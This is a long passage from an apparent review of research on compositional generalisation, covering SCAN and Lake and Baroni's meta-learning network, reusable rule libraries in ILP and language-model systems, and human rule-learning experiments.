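Lake and Baroni tried 180 versions of recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time. After training on a random 80 percent of the commands, the best version got 99.8 percent of the rest right. Accuracy was still about 93 percent after training on a random 4 percent of the commands.

Accuracy fell sharply when the test commands differed systematically from the training commands. When the training commands needed at most 22 actions and the test commands at least 24, the best version got 20.8 percent right. Another test followed Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument closely. The training set included "run", "run twice", "walk", "walk twice" and so on, but "jump" appeared only by itself. On test commands that combined "jump" with other words, the best version got 1.2 percent right.

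When "turn left" was the command that appeared only by itself, the best version reached 90.3 percent accuracy, because the action of turning left also occurs in commands such as "walk left" and the network had already produced it in many combinations. Adding 32 different combinations with "jump" to the training set raised accuracy on the remaining "jump" commands to 88.4 percent. The networks could generalise, but they needed dozens of examples where a learner with the rule for "twice" would have needed none. Some of their mistakes were also very unlike human ones. One network that had almost mastered "turn left" could carry out "jump right and turn left twice" but not "jump right and turn left".

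Lake and Baroni suggested two main remedies. One was to give networks more structure, such as separate modules for words like "twice". The other was learning-to-learn, in which a network would train in many environments with similar rules.

### What people do with nonsense words

Fodor and Pylyshyn's claims about human ability had rested mostly on thought experiments, which don't reveal how often people actually get such problems right. Lake, Linzen and Baroni (2019), in *Human few-shot learning of compositional instructions*, measured this with nonsense words, so that knowing English would be of little help. Participants had to turn each instruction into a row of coloured circles. They had 14 study examples, including these:

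| Instruction | Circles |
|---|---|
| gazzer | green |
| dax | yellow |
| blicket | pink |
| fep | red |
| fep zup dax | red, yellow, red |
| dax wif | yellow, yellow, yellow |
| dax kiki blicket | pink, yellow |
| fep zup dax kiki blicket | pink, red, yellow, red |

Four of the words stand for colours. "Wif" repeats the colour before it three times, "zup" puts the second colour between two copies of the first, and "kiki" reverses the order of what comes before and after it. One of the test instructions was "gazzer zup fep kiki dax wif". The word "gazzer" had appeared only by itself, as "jump" had in SCAN. The solution goes like this:

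1. The last example in the table shows that "kiki" applies after the other words, so it divides the instruction into "gazzer zup fep" and "dax wif".
2. "Gazzer zup fep" gives green, red, green.
3. "Dax wif" gives yellow, yellow, yellow.
4. "Kiki" puts the second part first, so the answer is yellow, yellow, yellow, green, red, green.

The answer has six circles, although no study example had more than four.

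The 25 participants who passed the attention checks got 84.3 percent of the instructions right when they learned the three function words one at a time. In the final stage, which required combining the words, accuracy was 76.0 percent among the 20 participants whose answers counted. The examples stayed on the screen, so the task tested generalisation, not memory. Without any exclusions, overall accuracy was 72.0 percent. Recurrent networks trained on the same 14 examples averaged no more than 2.5 percent.

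In about a quarter of their mistakes, participants translated each word into one circle. When they got an instruction with "kiki" wrong, they often kept the original order instead of reversing it. Lake, Linzen and Baroni concluded that people bring assumptions to the task, for example, that each word stands for exactly one circle and that the circles follow the order of the words.

This comparison has the same weakness as the one with Frostbite. The participants had used language all their lives, while the networks had only 14 examples to learn from. A fairer test would first train a network on similar problems.

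### Practice on 100,000 small languages

In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, Lake and Baroni (2023) gave that practice to a network and compared its results with the human results from 2019. They used a small transformer, the type of network behind today's large language models. A transformer can relate every word in its input to every other. This one had about 1.4 million weights and no special parts for symbols or rules.

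The network trained on 100,000 episodes, each with its own randomly generated language. Each language had four colour words and three function words, and each episode had up to 14 study examples and 10 queries. One function word might reverse its two arguments, while another might produce a pattern such as second, first, second, first, first. The training languages did not include the one that people had learned. After training, Lake and Baroni froze the weights and gave the network the same examples and queries as the participants. They called the method meta-learning for compositionality.

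Lake and Baroni report an average accuracy of 92.9 percent across ten runs, with every query answered correctly in the best run. A transformer trained only on the 14 study examples got no queries right in any run, even though the researchers stopped its training at the most favourable moment. Practice therefore accounted for the difference. This is strong evidence against the 2017 prediction, at least for compositionality in a small artificial language. Lake was also first author on the paper containing that prediction.

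The best run was also similar to people when Lake and Baroni drew its answers at random, according to the probabilities it gave them:

| | People | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 80.7% | 82.4% |
| Correct answers when the output was longer than in any study example | 72.5% | 77.8% |
| Share of errors that were word-by-word translations | 24.4% | 56.3% |
| Share of errors with "kiki" that kept the original order | 23.3% | 13.8% |

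Lake and Baroni built some of this similarity into the training. In about 20 percent of cases, they gave the network a typical human mistake as the target, either a word-by-word translation or a rule that might have its arguments swapped. They chose this figure to match human accuracy, so the close agreement in the first row of the table isn't independent evidence that the network learns as people do.

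A model with explicit rules did about as well as the network. Lake and Baroni gave it the correct rules and let it make the same kinds of mistakes people make. On a measure of how well each model predicted people's answers, where numbers closer to zero are better, the rule model scored −357.2 and the network −358.1. The network did clearly better on a second task, in which people guessed the meanings of unknown instructions without any examples. It scored −693.1 and the rule model −1,008.5, but the network had first trained on other participants' guesses. These results show that a network can imitate human composition well, but they don't rule out that people use rules.

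The same approach almost solved the "jump" problem in SCAN. Lake and Baroni shuffled word meanings from one episode to the next, and the error rate fell from 99.27 to 0.22 percent. But the network still got every command wrong in SCAN's test of longer action sequences. It also failed completely on three types of new sentence structure in COGS, a benchmark for translating English sentences into logical formulas.

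### Did the training supply the systematicity?

Lake and Baroni wrote that they had successfully addressed Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge. Critics replied that the network was systematic because its training episodes were systematic. The program that generated the languages always followed compositional rules, so the training was close to ideal practice for the test.

Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, checked how much the new languages differed from those used in training. Lake and Baroni had kept 200 episodes out of training for validation. In 179 of these, the combination of function words also occurred in the training episodes, if one ignores which nonsense words and colours were used. The network might therefore have memorised the combinations and only had to match the words to them.

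The best answer to the objection that the network memorised its rules is an experiment in the supplement to Lake and Baroni's 2023 paper. They identified 26 rules that had not occurred in training under any name, and the network applied them with more than 99 percent accuracy, which memorisation can't explain.

However, these rules were new only in a limited sense. Every function word in training produced between two and eight circles, and the 26 new rules also stayed within that range. When Goodale and Mascarenhas tried rules outside it, the network couldn't learn a word that meant "repeat nine times", or one that meant "repeat once", which leaves a colour as it is. With such words, it even failed to copy answers given in the study examples. The researchers then trained a new network on episodes without any rules of length four, and it couldn't reliably learn "repeat four times", although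 its training included both shorter and longer rules.

The network sometimes failed even on the language that people had learned. It could answer "gazzer zup gazzer kiki gazzer wif", one of the original queries, but it often gave a wrong answer when the first word was changed to "dax", which left the structure the same. Goodale and Mascarenhas tried 100 random queries with every assignment of words to colours. The network answered 51 of them correctly under every assignment, 24 under only some and 25 under none. They used a version trained only on correct answers, so it wasn't imitating human mistakes.

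Irrelevant details also affected accuracy. On the query beginning with "dax", accuracy was 62 percent when "gazzer" meant green but 16 percent when it meant yellow. At Lake's suggestion, Goodale and Mascarenhas shuffled the study examples to check whether their fixed order was the cause. Accuracy across all the assignments rose from 46 to 64 percent. This slightly strengthens the case for the network, but the order of the examples shouldn't have affected accuracy either.

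Woydt and colleagues consider such mistakes more serious than low accuracy. Someone who misunderstands a rule usually applies the same wrong rule every time, so another person can find the error and correct it. A network whose answer depends on the choice of colour doesn't seem to be applying any one rule.

Lake and Baroni had already accepted part of this criticism. They wrote that their method works when a new episode resembles the training episodes and that meta-learning alone won't take a standard network further. They also stressed that people aren't perfectly systematic, which is a fair point about accuracy, but human mistakes on this task followed recognisable patterns. Human results on the 100 new queries or on "repeat four times" would help. Goodale and Mascarenhas expect people to do much better than the network, but they didn't test anyone.

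The critics are right that the training supplied the systematicity, but Botvinick and colleagues made a similar point about BPL, whose designers built their own knowledge of composition into the program. Lake and Baroni put that knowledge into the training episodes instead. The 2023 experiment shows that systematicity can come from training rather than the network's design, but not that a network would acquire it without someone arranging the right practice.

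Whether this answers Fodor and Pylyshyn depends on what counts as an explanation. A supporter could say that the network composes because its training rewarded composition, which is a kind of explanation. Goodale and Mascarenhas reply that nothing in the method guarantees composition, whereas a symbolic design normally would. The 25 queries that the network never got right support their reply.

### Larger networks and more varied tasks

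Lake and Baroni modelled adults' ability to compose. They don't claim that people acquire this ability as their network did, by training on 100,000 invented languages. But they think children may improve it in a similar way, because children constantly meet new words and have to combine them with familiar ones. People also need years of schooling to become systematic in mathematics, logic and programming.

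Large language models are a useful test of whether a general network can learn to reuse what it knows, since most of their training text was not written to teach them to combine known parts in new ways. In 2023, Lake and Baroni gave the nonsense-word task to GPT-4, which got 58 percent right under the best conditions and 14 percent when the examples and queries were in random order. Language models have improved greatly since then, so these figures are now mainly of historical interest. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* reports that the ability to compose new material from examples in the input can come from meta-learning on related tasks, but also emerges in language models trained on large amounts of text.

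It is less clear why ordinary text should have this effect. One suggestion is that predicting the next word becomes a kind of meta-learning when there is enough training text. A story introduces a character, or a manual defines a term, and the reader needs that information to understand what follows. A model that can pick up a new meaning and combine it with what it has already learned will predict such passages better. If this is right, ordinary text contains many meta-learning episodes that nobody has to design.

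Redhardt, Akram and Schug found in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization* (2025) that a standard network's success depends on how many of the possible tasks its training covers. The SCAN results suggest that the choice of examples matters too. Networks trained on a random 4 percent of the commands reached about 93 percent accuracy, but networks trained on a far larger set in which "jump" never appeared in combination failed on almost all commands that combined it with other words. More data therefore helps most when it shows each part in varied combinations.

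Variety doesn't always help, though. In Lake and Baroni's episodes, short rules were more common than long ones. When Goodale and Mascarenhas made all lengths from two to eight equally common, the new network had trouble generalising at all. They don't explain why, and a larger network or longer training might have fixed this.

Woydt and colleagues leave open whether scale will be enough. They also criticise the 2023 network for having to answer in one pass, with no chance to check its guess against the examples. A person who thinks a word means "three times" can look back, find an example with only two circles and change their mind. Woydt and colleagues see progress towards this in language models trained by reinforcement learning to reason before they answer. Such a model can write down a rule it has inferred, test it on the examples and use it in the next step, even though nobody built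 the rule into the network.

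## Does a store of learned rules speed up new learning?

A fair test compares a learner that keeps its earlier solutions with the same learner starting from nothing. Both should get the same amount of computation, since building a store takes computation that the other learner could have spent on the new task. Few experiments meet both conditions, and their results range from very large gains to none.

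### Task sequences for a neural logic network

He and colleagues trained a network on sequences of four related tasks in arithmetic, trees and graphs. In the graph sequence, the network started with two predicates, one for which points (nodes) have a link between them and one for which nodes are red. It then learned the following predicates in order:

1. A node is next to a red node.
2. The shortest path between two nodes has exactly two links.
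3. A node has a red node at exactly that distance.
4. A node has several red nodes at that distance.

The tree sequence started from "parent" and went from finding the root, through paths with odd and even numbers of links, to "ancestor". The arithmetic sequence used the numbers from 0 to 79 and ended with divisibility.

The network was a Neural Logic Machine, an architecture that Dong and colleagues introduced in 2019. Each layer takes in predicates, represented as values for every object or pair of objects, and produces new ones. Stacking layers gives more complex predicates, much as one rule can build on another. Between tasks, He and colleagues carried over a set of shared layers, which they called the knowledge base. They added a new output layer with random weights for each task.

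For comparison, they trained the same kind of network on each task alone, with four runs of each. Both did equally well on the first task of each sequence, when there was nothing to reuse. On the later tree and graph tasks, error fell clearly faster in the network that had learned the earlier tasks. The difference was small in arithmetic, where the tasks were easy for both.

He and colleagues also tried five tasks in BlocksWorld, a standard test in which an agent stacks blocks into a required arrangement. They used six blocks, a penalty of 0.1 for each step and a reward of 100 for success. An agent exploring by itself hardly ever reached the reward, so they gave every learner 50,000 recorded moves per task, a mix of moves from a planning program and random actions. Earlier learning made no difference on the first three tasks, which were relatively simple. On the last two, the network with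 earlier experience learned much faster, and the network that trained on each task alone sometimes never found the best solution.

These results show forward transfer, but they are weak evidence about logic rules because the weights of the shared layers keep changing and nobody can read a rule out of them. The network also forgot earlier tasks, as its error on them rose when training moved on. Replaying examples from all the earlier tasks fixed this without noticeably slowing training on the current one. In the tree sequence, the error on the first task had stopped falling, then dropped to zero once training on the second began. He and colleagues count this as backward transfer, though replay also gives the network more practice on the first task.

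The experiment also doesn't compare rules with neural modules. Training on each task alone is an easy baseline to beat, and Mendez and Eaton's modules, or an ordinary network with the same earlier training, might also have beaten it. Finding out whether the logical design matters would require running those learners on the same sequences. The learning curves also leave out the training on earlier tasks.

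### Parts that stay fixed

Hara and Watanabe (2026), in *Learning Programs as Neural Networks for Generalization and Reuse*, solved the problem of changing weights by freezing each learned part. Their learner trains a small network, called a circuit, on examples of a relation in families or graphs of 10 to 40 objects. A separate program then tries to extract a logical formula from the circuit and prove both that the circuit always computes this formula and that the formula is equivalent to the correct definition. If both proofs succeed, the circuit is added to the library and its weights are frozen. The circuit is then guaranteed to compute the relation correctly, as a logic rule would, at least under exact arithmetic.

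They made ten attempts at each of 14 tasks and kept the first circuit that passed for each. The attempts succeeded 74 times out of 100 on the ten main tasks and 22 times out of 40 on four auxiliary tasks, which supplied parts for the others. Of the 44 failures, 18 circuits were definitely wrong, and the checker couldn't determine whether the other 26 were correct.

One advantage of a store is that a learner needs to find a difficult part only once. For example, only one of ten attempts at the "sister" relation succeeded, but all ten attempts at the later task "has a sister" reused the circuit from that one success, and all of them succeeded.

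Good parts don't guarantee success, however. The learner succeeded every time at finding paths of up to two links and of up to four links, but only twice in ten attempts at paths of up to six. One of the successful circuits is equivalent to these rules:

```
reach6(X,Y) :- reach4(X,Y).
reach6(X,Y) :- reach2(X,Z), reach4(Z,Y).
```

The researchers' definition puts the four-link path before the two-link path. The learner found the opposite order, which is equally correct, so it hadn't simply copied their formula.

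Six of the main tasks required reuse, and 37 attempts at them succeeded. In all 37 circuits, disabling any required part increased the number of errors, which shows that the circuits used their parts. But the researchers had specified which parts each task must use. When those parts were enough to build the answer, the researchers also cut off access to the original relations, leaving little alternative to reuse. They didn't run the same tasks without reuse, and they say its contribution still needs to be measured. The experiment therefore shows that networks can build on frozen parts, but it doesn't show that doing so is faster.

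Borys and Stepanova (2026), in *Learning Compositional Symbolic Task Rules from Demonstrations with Inductive Logic Programming*, reused ordinary written rules. In their simulation, a robot has to build towers with stone at the bottom, then brick, then glass, then wood. An ILP system called Popper learned from correct and incorrect examples which material belongs at each level, then what counts as a tower, and then where towers may stand. After each step, the researchers added the new rules to its background knowledge. With simpler names for the predicates, the main rule for a tower is:

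```
tower(Blocks,Z) :- head(Blocks,B), level(B,Z), tail(Blocks,Rest),
                   next(Z,Z2), tower(Rest,Z2).
```

The first block must suit level Z, and the remaining blocks must form a tower starting one level higher. A second rule covers the last block.

The training examples had towers of two and three blocks. The tests used new blocks, required a tower of four and closed off the building sites used in training. None of the examples showed wood at the fourth level, so the researchers wrote a rule for that by hand. The learned tower rule then covered towers of four without more training, because it refers to "level" by name.

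On average, the system needed 243 examples to learn all three sets of rules perfectly, or 77 when the researchers picked informative ones. Learning and planning together took a few seconds. Borys and Stepanova argue that learning everything as one program would be difficult or impossible because there would be too many candidates. This is consistent with the arithmetic of the search, but they didn't test it. They also chose the three targets, their order and the predicates available for each.

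Tests in larger environments usually examine whether one finished rule still works with more objects, not whether it speeds up the learning of another. Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming*, extract logic rules from the behaviour of trained agents and measure how often the rules match what the agents do, partly to judge which parts of a policy are likely to generalise. Tests in larger environments can also be too easy. When Hara and Watanabe tested six-link paths on graphs of 500 objects, every pair they recorded had such a path, so a circuit that always answered "yes" would have scored 100 percent.

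### Libraries that grow by themselves

In all these experiments, researchers chose the intermediate tasks. Cropper's Playgol system instead generates random tasks before attempting the ones it is meant to solve. It solves as many of these random tasks as it can and stores the solutions as logic rules. Cropper compares this to a child who discovers how to make a stable wall while playing with Lego, before anyone asks the child to build a house.

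In the main test, a robot on a grid could move in four directions and pick up or drop a ball. Each task gave starting and final positions for the robot and the ball, and the system had 60 seconds to find a program that led from one to the other. On a five-by-five grid, it solved 12 percent of 1,000 tasks without playing and almost all of them after 1,000 play tasks. On a six-by-six grid, its success rate rose from 7 percent to over 60 percent after 1,200 play tasks.

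The playing system probably didn't do better just because it happened to practise the test tasks. Cropper calculated that it would have to draw about five million random tasks on the smaller grid to expect to meet them all, so 1,000 could have included very few. The playing system did have more time, because it also had up to 60 seconds for each play task. With 1,000 tasks of each kind, it had up to twice as much time in total. But doubling the time for each test task would probably not have closed such a large gap, because the number of candidate programs grows exponentially with their length.

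I think this is the clearest evidence that stored logic rules can speed up learning. The system stored actual rules, nobody told it which ones to look for, and the baseline was the same system without the stored rules. The tasks were also ideal for reuse, because they all involved moving around the same grid with the same six actions.

Kevin Ellis and colleagues took a different approach in *DreamCoder* (2020), which describes a system that learns to write programs in eight subject areas. It alternates between three activities:

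- While "awake", it tries to solve tasks with the functions in its library.
- In one "sleep" phase, it looks for pieces that its solutions have in common and adds them to the library as new functions.
- In the other, it makes up programs from the library, works out which tasks they would solve, and trains a neural network to predict the useful functions from the task.

The network addresses the main weakness of a large library, which is the number of combinations to search. If it could narrow the choices for each part of a three-condition rule from 100 stored predicates to the ten most likely, the search would start with a thousand combinations instead of a million. The other predicates would stay in the library.

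### Language models that rarely reused their libraries

Language models made it much easier to build such systems, since a model can write a function or a proof, store it and receive it again in a later prompt. The papers on two early mathematics systems, LEGO-Prover and TroVE, reported higher accuracy and attributed it to the systems' libraries. LEGO-Prover wrote formal proofs and stored lemmas, which are small proved results used as steps in larger proofs. TroVE solved problems by writing short Python programs and stored useful functions.

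In *Library Learning Doesn't*, Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2024) checked whether LEGO-Prover and TroVE used what they had stored. LEGO-Prover had learned over 20,000 lemmas, but only 1,233 of them appeared in the prompts for its successful final attempts, and exactly one appeared word for word in two solutions. TroVE finished with 15 functions and reused two of them in correct answers, a test for perfect squares and a test for primes. It reused them successfully three times in total across 3,201 questions.

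They then prevented reuse. When they gave LEGO-Prover a separate library for each problem, it solved only one fewer problem, although this test had just 12 problems. When they stopped TroVE from using its library but allowed it the same number of attempts, it did better in three of the four branches of mathematics they tried, and two of these improvements were statistically significant.

A stored lemma might still help if the model adapts it rather than copying it exactly. Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2025), in *LLM Library Learning Fails*, looked for this by measuring how much of each lemma appeared in LEGO-Prover's solutions. Individual solutions did contain recognisable parts of lemmas from the prompt. But these lemmas appeared in two different solutions no more often than lemmas the model had never received, which suggests that most were too specific to help with another problem.

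The apparent gain came from extra computing. While one part of LEGO-Prover wrote proofs, another was busy improving lemmas, and the original comparison didn't count that work. Each attempt cost about six times as much as an attempt by a simpler method without a library, and about 14 times as much with one of the language models. Matching the costs changed the results:

| Language model | Simpler method | LEGO-Prover, same number of attempts | LEGO-Prover, same cost |
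|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 35.9% | 25.8% | 17.5% |
| GPT-4o | 23.1% | 29.3% | 23.8% |
| o3-mini | 19.4% | 27.8% | 15.3% |

The rows cover different numbers of problems, so figures can be compared only within a row. With GPT-4o and o3-mini, LEGO-Prover did better when both methods made the same number of attempts, but that advantage disappeared at equal cost.

Sesterhenn, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues (2025), in *A Compute-Matched Re-Evaluation of TroVE on MATH*, found the same problem with TroVE. In the original comparison, accuracy was 20 percent with the library and 12 percent without it. When the method without the library also got 15 attempts per question, its accuracy rose to 24 percent. TroVE reached 25 percent after the researchers corrected a mistake in how its program chose among answers, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

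These studies refute the claims made for two systems, but they don't show that learned libraries can't help language models. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues suspected that the questions in TroVE's test were too varied for any learned library to be useful. Standard Python libraries already contained most of the functions that the questions had in common, and the language model knew how to use them. Storing a function that checks for prime numbers, for example, saves little work if a ready-made one exists.

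### Smaller and better-organised libraries

Later systems put more work into deciding what to keep. The two main methods are forgetting, which removes items that are unlikely to be useful, and refactoring, which rewrites the library so that fewer, more general items do the same work. For example, a system that has stored separate functions for sorting numbers by their last digit and sorting words by their length can replace both with a single function that sorts by any given property.

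Xujie Si, who co-wrote the critical studies of LEGO-Prover, also worked on *DreamProver* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), which adapts the wake-sleep cycle to mathematical proofs. In the wake phase, the system tries to prove theorems from a training set and breaks the hard ones into smaller results. In the sleep phase, it groups similar results, prompts a language model for a general lemma that would help with each group, and keeps only the lemmas it can prove. It also discards the lemmas it uses least. This keeps the library below 100 lemmas, few enough to fit in a single prompt.

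The system learned from 100 training problems in each of three areas: inequalities, number theory and combinatorics. On new problems, it used an average of 58 percent of its lemmas, and they contributed to 71 percent of the proofs it found. It used 35 of its 41 lemmas about inequalities but only 29 of its 75 about number theory.

Zhang, Sun and colleagues also changed how the system built its library and tested each version on 154 inequalities:

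| Version | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Full system | 104 |
| One pass instead of repeated cycles | 76 |
| One pass, without grouping similar results | 53 |
| No library | 55 |
| One pass, with retrieval as in LEGO-Prover | 61 |

The version that didn't group similar results produced a very large library of specific lemmas, in which useful ones were hard to find. It did no better than the system without a library. The full system nearly doubled the number of problems solved, although the comparison doesn't include the computation needed to learn the lemmas.

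VeriBase, a system for proving programs correct, gives similar results on a larger scale. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *VeriBase* that a stored function is much more useful with proofs of what it does. If a library contains a sorting function and a proof that its output is always in order, a later proof can use that fact without examining the function again. VeriBase therefore stores each function with the theorems about it. When it makes a function more general, it adapts the theorems too, and a proof checker verifies the result.

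The researchers built a general library from 4,191 programming tasks and tested it on three other sets of tasks with three language models. Each model had 30 minutes per task, with or without the library. With the library, average success rose from 63.0 to 73.0 percent and average time fell by 13 percent. Success improved in all nine combinations of model and task set. The equal time limit addresses part of the earlier criticism. The library cost about $431 to build.

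In one case, after solving a problem about chairs in a waiting room, VeriBase stored a function for finding the largest number in a list and two theorems about it. A later task, which also involved finding a maximum, was to find how much of a line a set of intervals could cover after one was removed. One of the language models ran out of time on this task without the library but solved it in 213 seconds with it.

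Another experiment used 100 tasks and one model to find out which steps in building the library mattered:

| What the model could search | Stored items | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 69 |
| The original solutions | 37,603 | 72 |
| A library without generalisation | 9,964 | 71 |
| A library without merging or filtering | 17,145 | 65 |
| The full library | 5,940 | 85 |

The smallest library helped by far the most. The library built without merging or filtering had almost three times as many items and did worse than no library, though a difference of four tasks in 100 could be due to chance. Keeping the original solutions, the simplest way to build a store, helped very little.

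The researchers also counted how often the models used the general library together with libraries built for each set of tasks. Of 661 successful solutions, 117 named a stored function and 173 named a stored theorem. Many solutions therefore named neither, although the count leaves out indirect uses. Direct reuse was still far more common than in LEGO-Prover or TroVE.

Another system updates its library while it works through the test problems. *Test-Time Learning with an Evolving Library* (2026) compares it with other methods at a range of amounts of computation, as the critics had recommended. On a set of competition mathematics problems, the system did better than the other methods throughout that range, even though maintaining the library took one or two extra language model calls per round.

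### Storing a whole procedure

The simplest kind of reuse is to repeat a procedure that worked before. AI agents that operate a computer usually plan every click from scratch, even for a task they have done many times. In *Neuro-Symbolic Computer Use*, Suh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) instead had a system turn one attempt at a task into a program. The program hard-codes the steps that stay the same and calls a neural network for anything that depends on the screen, such as finding the "submit" button. If the program fails, other models locate the error and rewrite the program.

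Suh and colleagues, who did the work at the company Simular, ran each task three times. They used two collections of tasks, one with everyday software (OSWorld) and one with scientific software (ScienceBoard):

| Tasks and model | Average success: planning each time | Average success: stored program | Success in all three runs: planning each time | Success in all three runs: stored program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
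| OSWorld, GPT-5.6 Terra | 55.9% | 53.6% | 34.6% | 50.4% |
| OSWorld, Claude Opus 5 | 74.1% | 72.9% | 68.4% | 72.0% |
| ScienceBoard, GPT-5.6 Terra | 27.0% | 29.2% | 13.6% | 26.0% |
| ScienceBoard, Claude Opus 5 | 38.7% | 48.7% | 29.6% | 42.6% |

On OSWorld, the stored programs succeeded slightly less often on average than an agent that plans each time, but they were much more consistent. Such an agent may succeed on one run and fail on the next, while a stored program usually does the same thing again. The programs were also 3.4 to 5.1 times faster and cost between 1/15 and 1/217 as much per run.

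Building a program costs money, so it pays only if the task recurs often enough. The number of runs needed to break even is:

```
runs to break even = cost of building / (cost of planning each time − cost of running the program)
```

If a program costs $5 to build and saves 50 cents per run, it breaks even after ten runs. In these experiments, breaking even took between 3 and 27 runs.

This reuse is limited, since each program repeats one type of task and doesn't become part of a solution to a different one. The programs did transfer to new versions of the same task. Suh and colleagues built some of them using only variants of the original tasks, with different details, such as another date or file name, or a different starting state, such as a closed document. On the original tasks, which the system hadn't practised, the rate at which these programs succeeded in all three runs was 8.6 to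 17.5 percentage points higher than for programs from AutoRPA, another method for learning reusable procedures.

### What predicts a gain

A store helps most when the new tasks share parts with the old ones and the learner can't easily get those parts elsewhere. Playgol's tasks all took place on one grid, whereas TroVE's questions had little in common beyond what Python already provided. Adding a library built from the same kind of tasks as the test raised VeriBase's average success from 73.0 to 78.5 percent, although it slightly lowered two of the nine scores. Adding more tasks to the general library had a smaller effect. On one set of tasks, the model solved problems about as quickly with a library built from 500 tasks as with one built from 4,191, though it eventually solved somewhat more with the larger library.

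The order of the tasks should matter too, because a part can help only with tasks that come after it. He and colleagues arranged their BlocksWorld tasks by how well a network learned each one alone, and Hara and Watanabe always taught the parts before the tasks that needed them. But neither group tested the same tasks in a different order, so their experiments don't show how much the order contributed. A teacher may not be necessary to set the order, since Playgol produces one by searching for short programs before longer ones.

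Stored solutions also have to be correct, and passing a test may not establish that. Two of Hara and Watanabe's circuits for counting a node's links made no errors on any test example, but they would have given wrong answers on a graph with only red nodes, and so might anything built on them. Repairs made a large difference in the computer-use experiments. On the scientific tasks with Claude Opus 5, programs that the system had converted from earlier attempts succeeded in all three runs 9.5 percent of the time without repairs and 42.6 percent of the time with them.

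A library of correct and relevant rules helps little if the learner can't find the right one. DreamCoder trains a network to suggest likely functions, DreamProver keeps its library small enough to read in full, and VeriBase combines a search program with merging and filtering. However, with one of the three language models, VeriBase's general library reduced the time per task but raised the cost by 18 to 33 percent because the model had to read the search results as well as the task.

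## Do people learn new tasks by recombining rules?

Stored rules can speed up a machine's learning, but that doesn't show that people learn the same way. Psychologists can't directly observe the rules a person has stored, so they change the order of examples, disguise familiar objects or offer help, and measure how much better or worse people learn.

### Magic eggs and the order of examples

Zhao, Lucas and Bramley (2023), in *A model of conceptual bootstrapping in human cognition*, tested whether people store a simple idea and then build a harder one from it. On a screen, a "magic egg" with stripes and spots bumped into a stick made of segments and changed the stick's length. Participants had to work out the rule:

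```
new length = stripes × old length − spots
```

An egg with two stripes and one spot would therefore turn a stick of three segments into one of five. Participants watched three examples, wrote down their best guess and predicted what would happen to eight new sticks. They then watched three more examples, with the first three still on the screen, and repeated the exercise. Zhao and colleagues ran four experiments with 570 people in total, and swapped the roles of the stripes and spots in two of them.

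One group started with three examples in which only the stripes mattered, so the multiplication was fairly easy to spot. Another group saw the same six examples but started with the three harder ones. The order made a large difference:

| | Easy examples first | Hard examples first |
|---|---|---|
| Complicated guess after three examples | 31.7% | 89% |
| Final predictions that matched the rule | 44.7% | 22.6% |
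| Wrote down the correct rule at the end | 37.8% | 6% |

Random guessing would have matched the rule about 6 percent of the time. Many people who started with the hard examples invented elaborate rules, such as one that compared the number of stripes with the number of spots. When they later saw the easy examples, half of them kept their rules or made them more elaborate. An early idea can therefore hinder learning as well as help it.

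In the group that saw the easy examples first, 79 percent of those who discovered the multiplication went on to find the whole rule. This doesn't by itself show that the first discovery helped with the second, because people who are good at such puzzles would tend to do well at both stages. Comparing the two groups avoids this problem, because people were randomly assigned to see the examples in one order or the other.

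The order effect shows that people carried something over from the first three examples, but not what it was. To find out, Zhao and colleagues gave a third group the easy examples first, followed by three eggs that each had exactly one stripe. Two rules then fitted all six examples equally well:

```
(stripes × old length) − spots
stripes × (old length − spots)
```

Someone who had stored "stripes × old length" as a single piece should prefer the first rule. In the first two experiments, 24.5 percent of this group wrote down the first rule and only one person wrote down the second. But people might also prefer the first rule because they learned at school to multiply before they subtract.

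The last two experiments therefore reversed the order, so that participants met the subtraction first. If they stored "old length − spots" and built on it, they should have favoured the second rule, but only five of the 126 people who saw this order wrote it down. Eleven wrote down the first rule, which was 8.7 percent, compared with 25.4 percent under the original order. Zhao and colleagues suggest that people like to combine ideas by adding and subtracting, and that some scrolled back and worked through the examples in their own order.

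Zhao and colleagues also built a computer model that stores promising rules and their parts, then uses them as building blocks in its next search. The version that best predicted people's answers sometimes processed the examples in reverse, to account for people scrolling back. A similar model that didn't store rules failed to reproduce the order effect, because it usually found the right rule once it had all six examples, whatever their order. Four models without explicit rules, which relied on similarity or on fitting curves to the data, did much worse.

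This is good evidence for storage and reuse, but it doesn't settle the dispute with those who expect reuse to emerge in a general network. The models without rules learned only from the handful of examples in the experiment. None had practised on thousands of related problems, as Lake and Baroni's network had before the nonsense-word task.

### A hundred puzzles about lists

The egg experiments used one rule and a few variations on it. In *Symbolic metaprogram search improves learning efficiency and explains rule learning in humans*, Rule, Piantadosi and colleagues (2024) tested almost 400 people on 100 rules for turning one list of numbers into another. On each trial, participants saw a list, typed the output they expected and then saw the correct one. They had 11 trials to learn each rule.

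One of the easier rules writes each item twice, turning [1, 3, 9, 7] into [1, 1, 3, 3, 9, 9, 7, 7]. Nearly everyone worked it out within three examples. A harder rule turns [7, 9, 0, 2, 6, 8, 3, 4, 6] into [0, 9, 7, 4, 6, 3]. It lists the third, second and first items, then the number 4, then the fifth and seventh items. About half of the participants never worked it out.

Average accuracy was 52 percent, but it ranged from 4 to 87 percent depending on the rule. Programming experience made little difference. People who reported none averaged 49 percent, compared with 53 percent for those with substantial academic or professional experience.

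Rule and colleagues compared these results with six computer models. Their own, called MPL, searches for a series of techniques that will turn the examples into a rule, much as a programmer revises a draft. It learns the doubling rule like this:

1. It memorises the examples as separate facts.
2. It splits each fact into a first step and a remainder. The output for a list that starts with 1 is 1, 1, followed by the output for the rest of the list. The output for a list that starts with 3 is 3, 3, followed by the output for the rest.
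3. It lines up these statements, keeps what they have in common and puts a variable where they differ. The output for a list that starts with x is then x, x, followed by the output for the rest.

The third technique, anti-unification, saves a great deal of search because the examples show where the variables belong. A model that builds rules without first analyzing the examples has to find those places by trial and error.

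With 500,000 search steps per trial, MPL and another program-learning model, Fleet, matched human accuracy. Metagol, an ILP system that searches exhaustively through logic rules, learned no more of the list rules than people at the 25th percentile. Codex, an early language model for writing code, reached about that level, though its result is weak evidence about today's language models.

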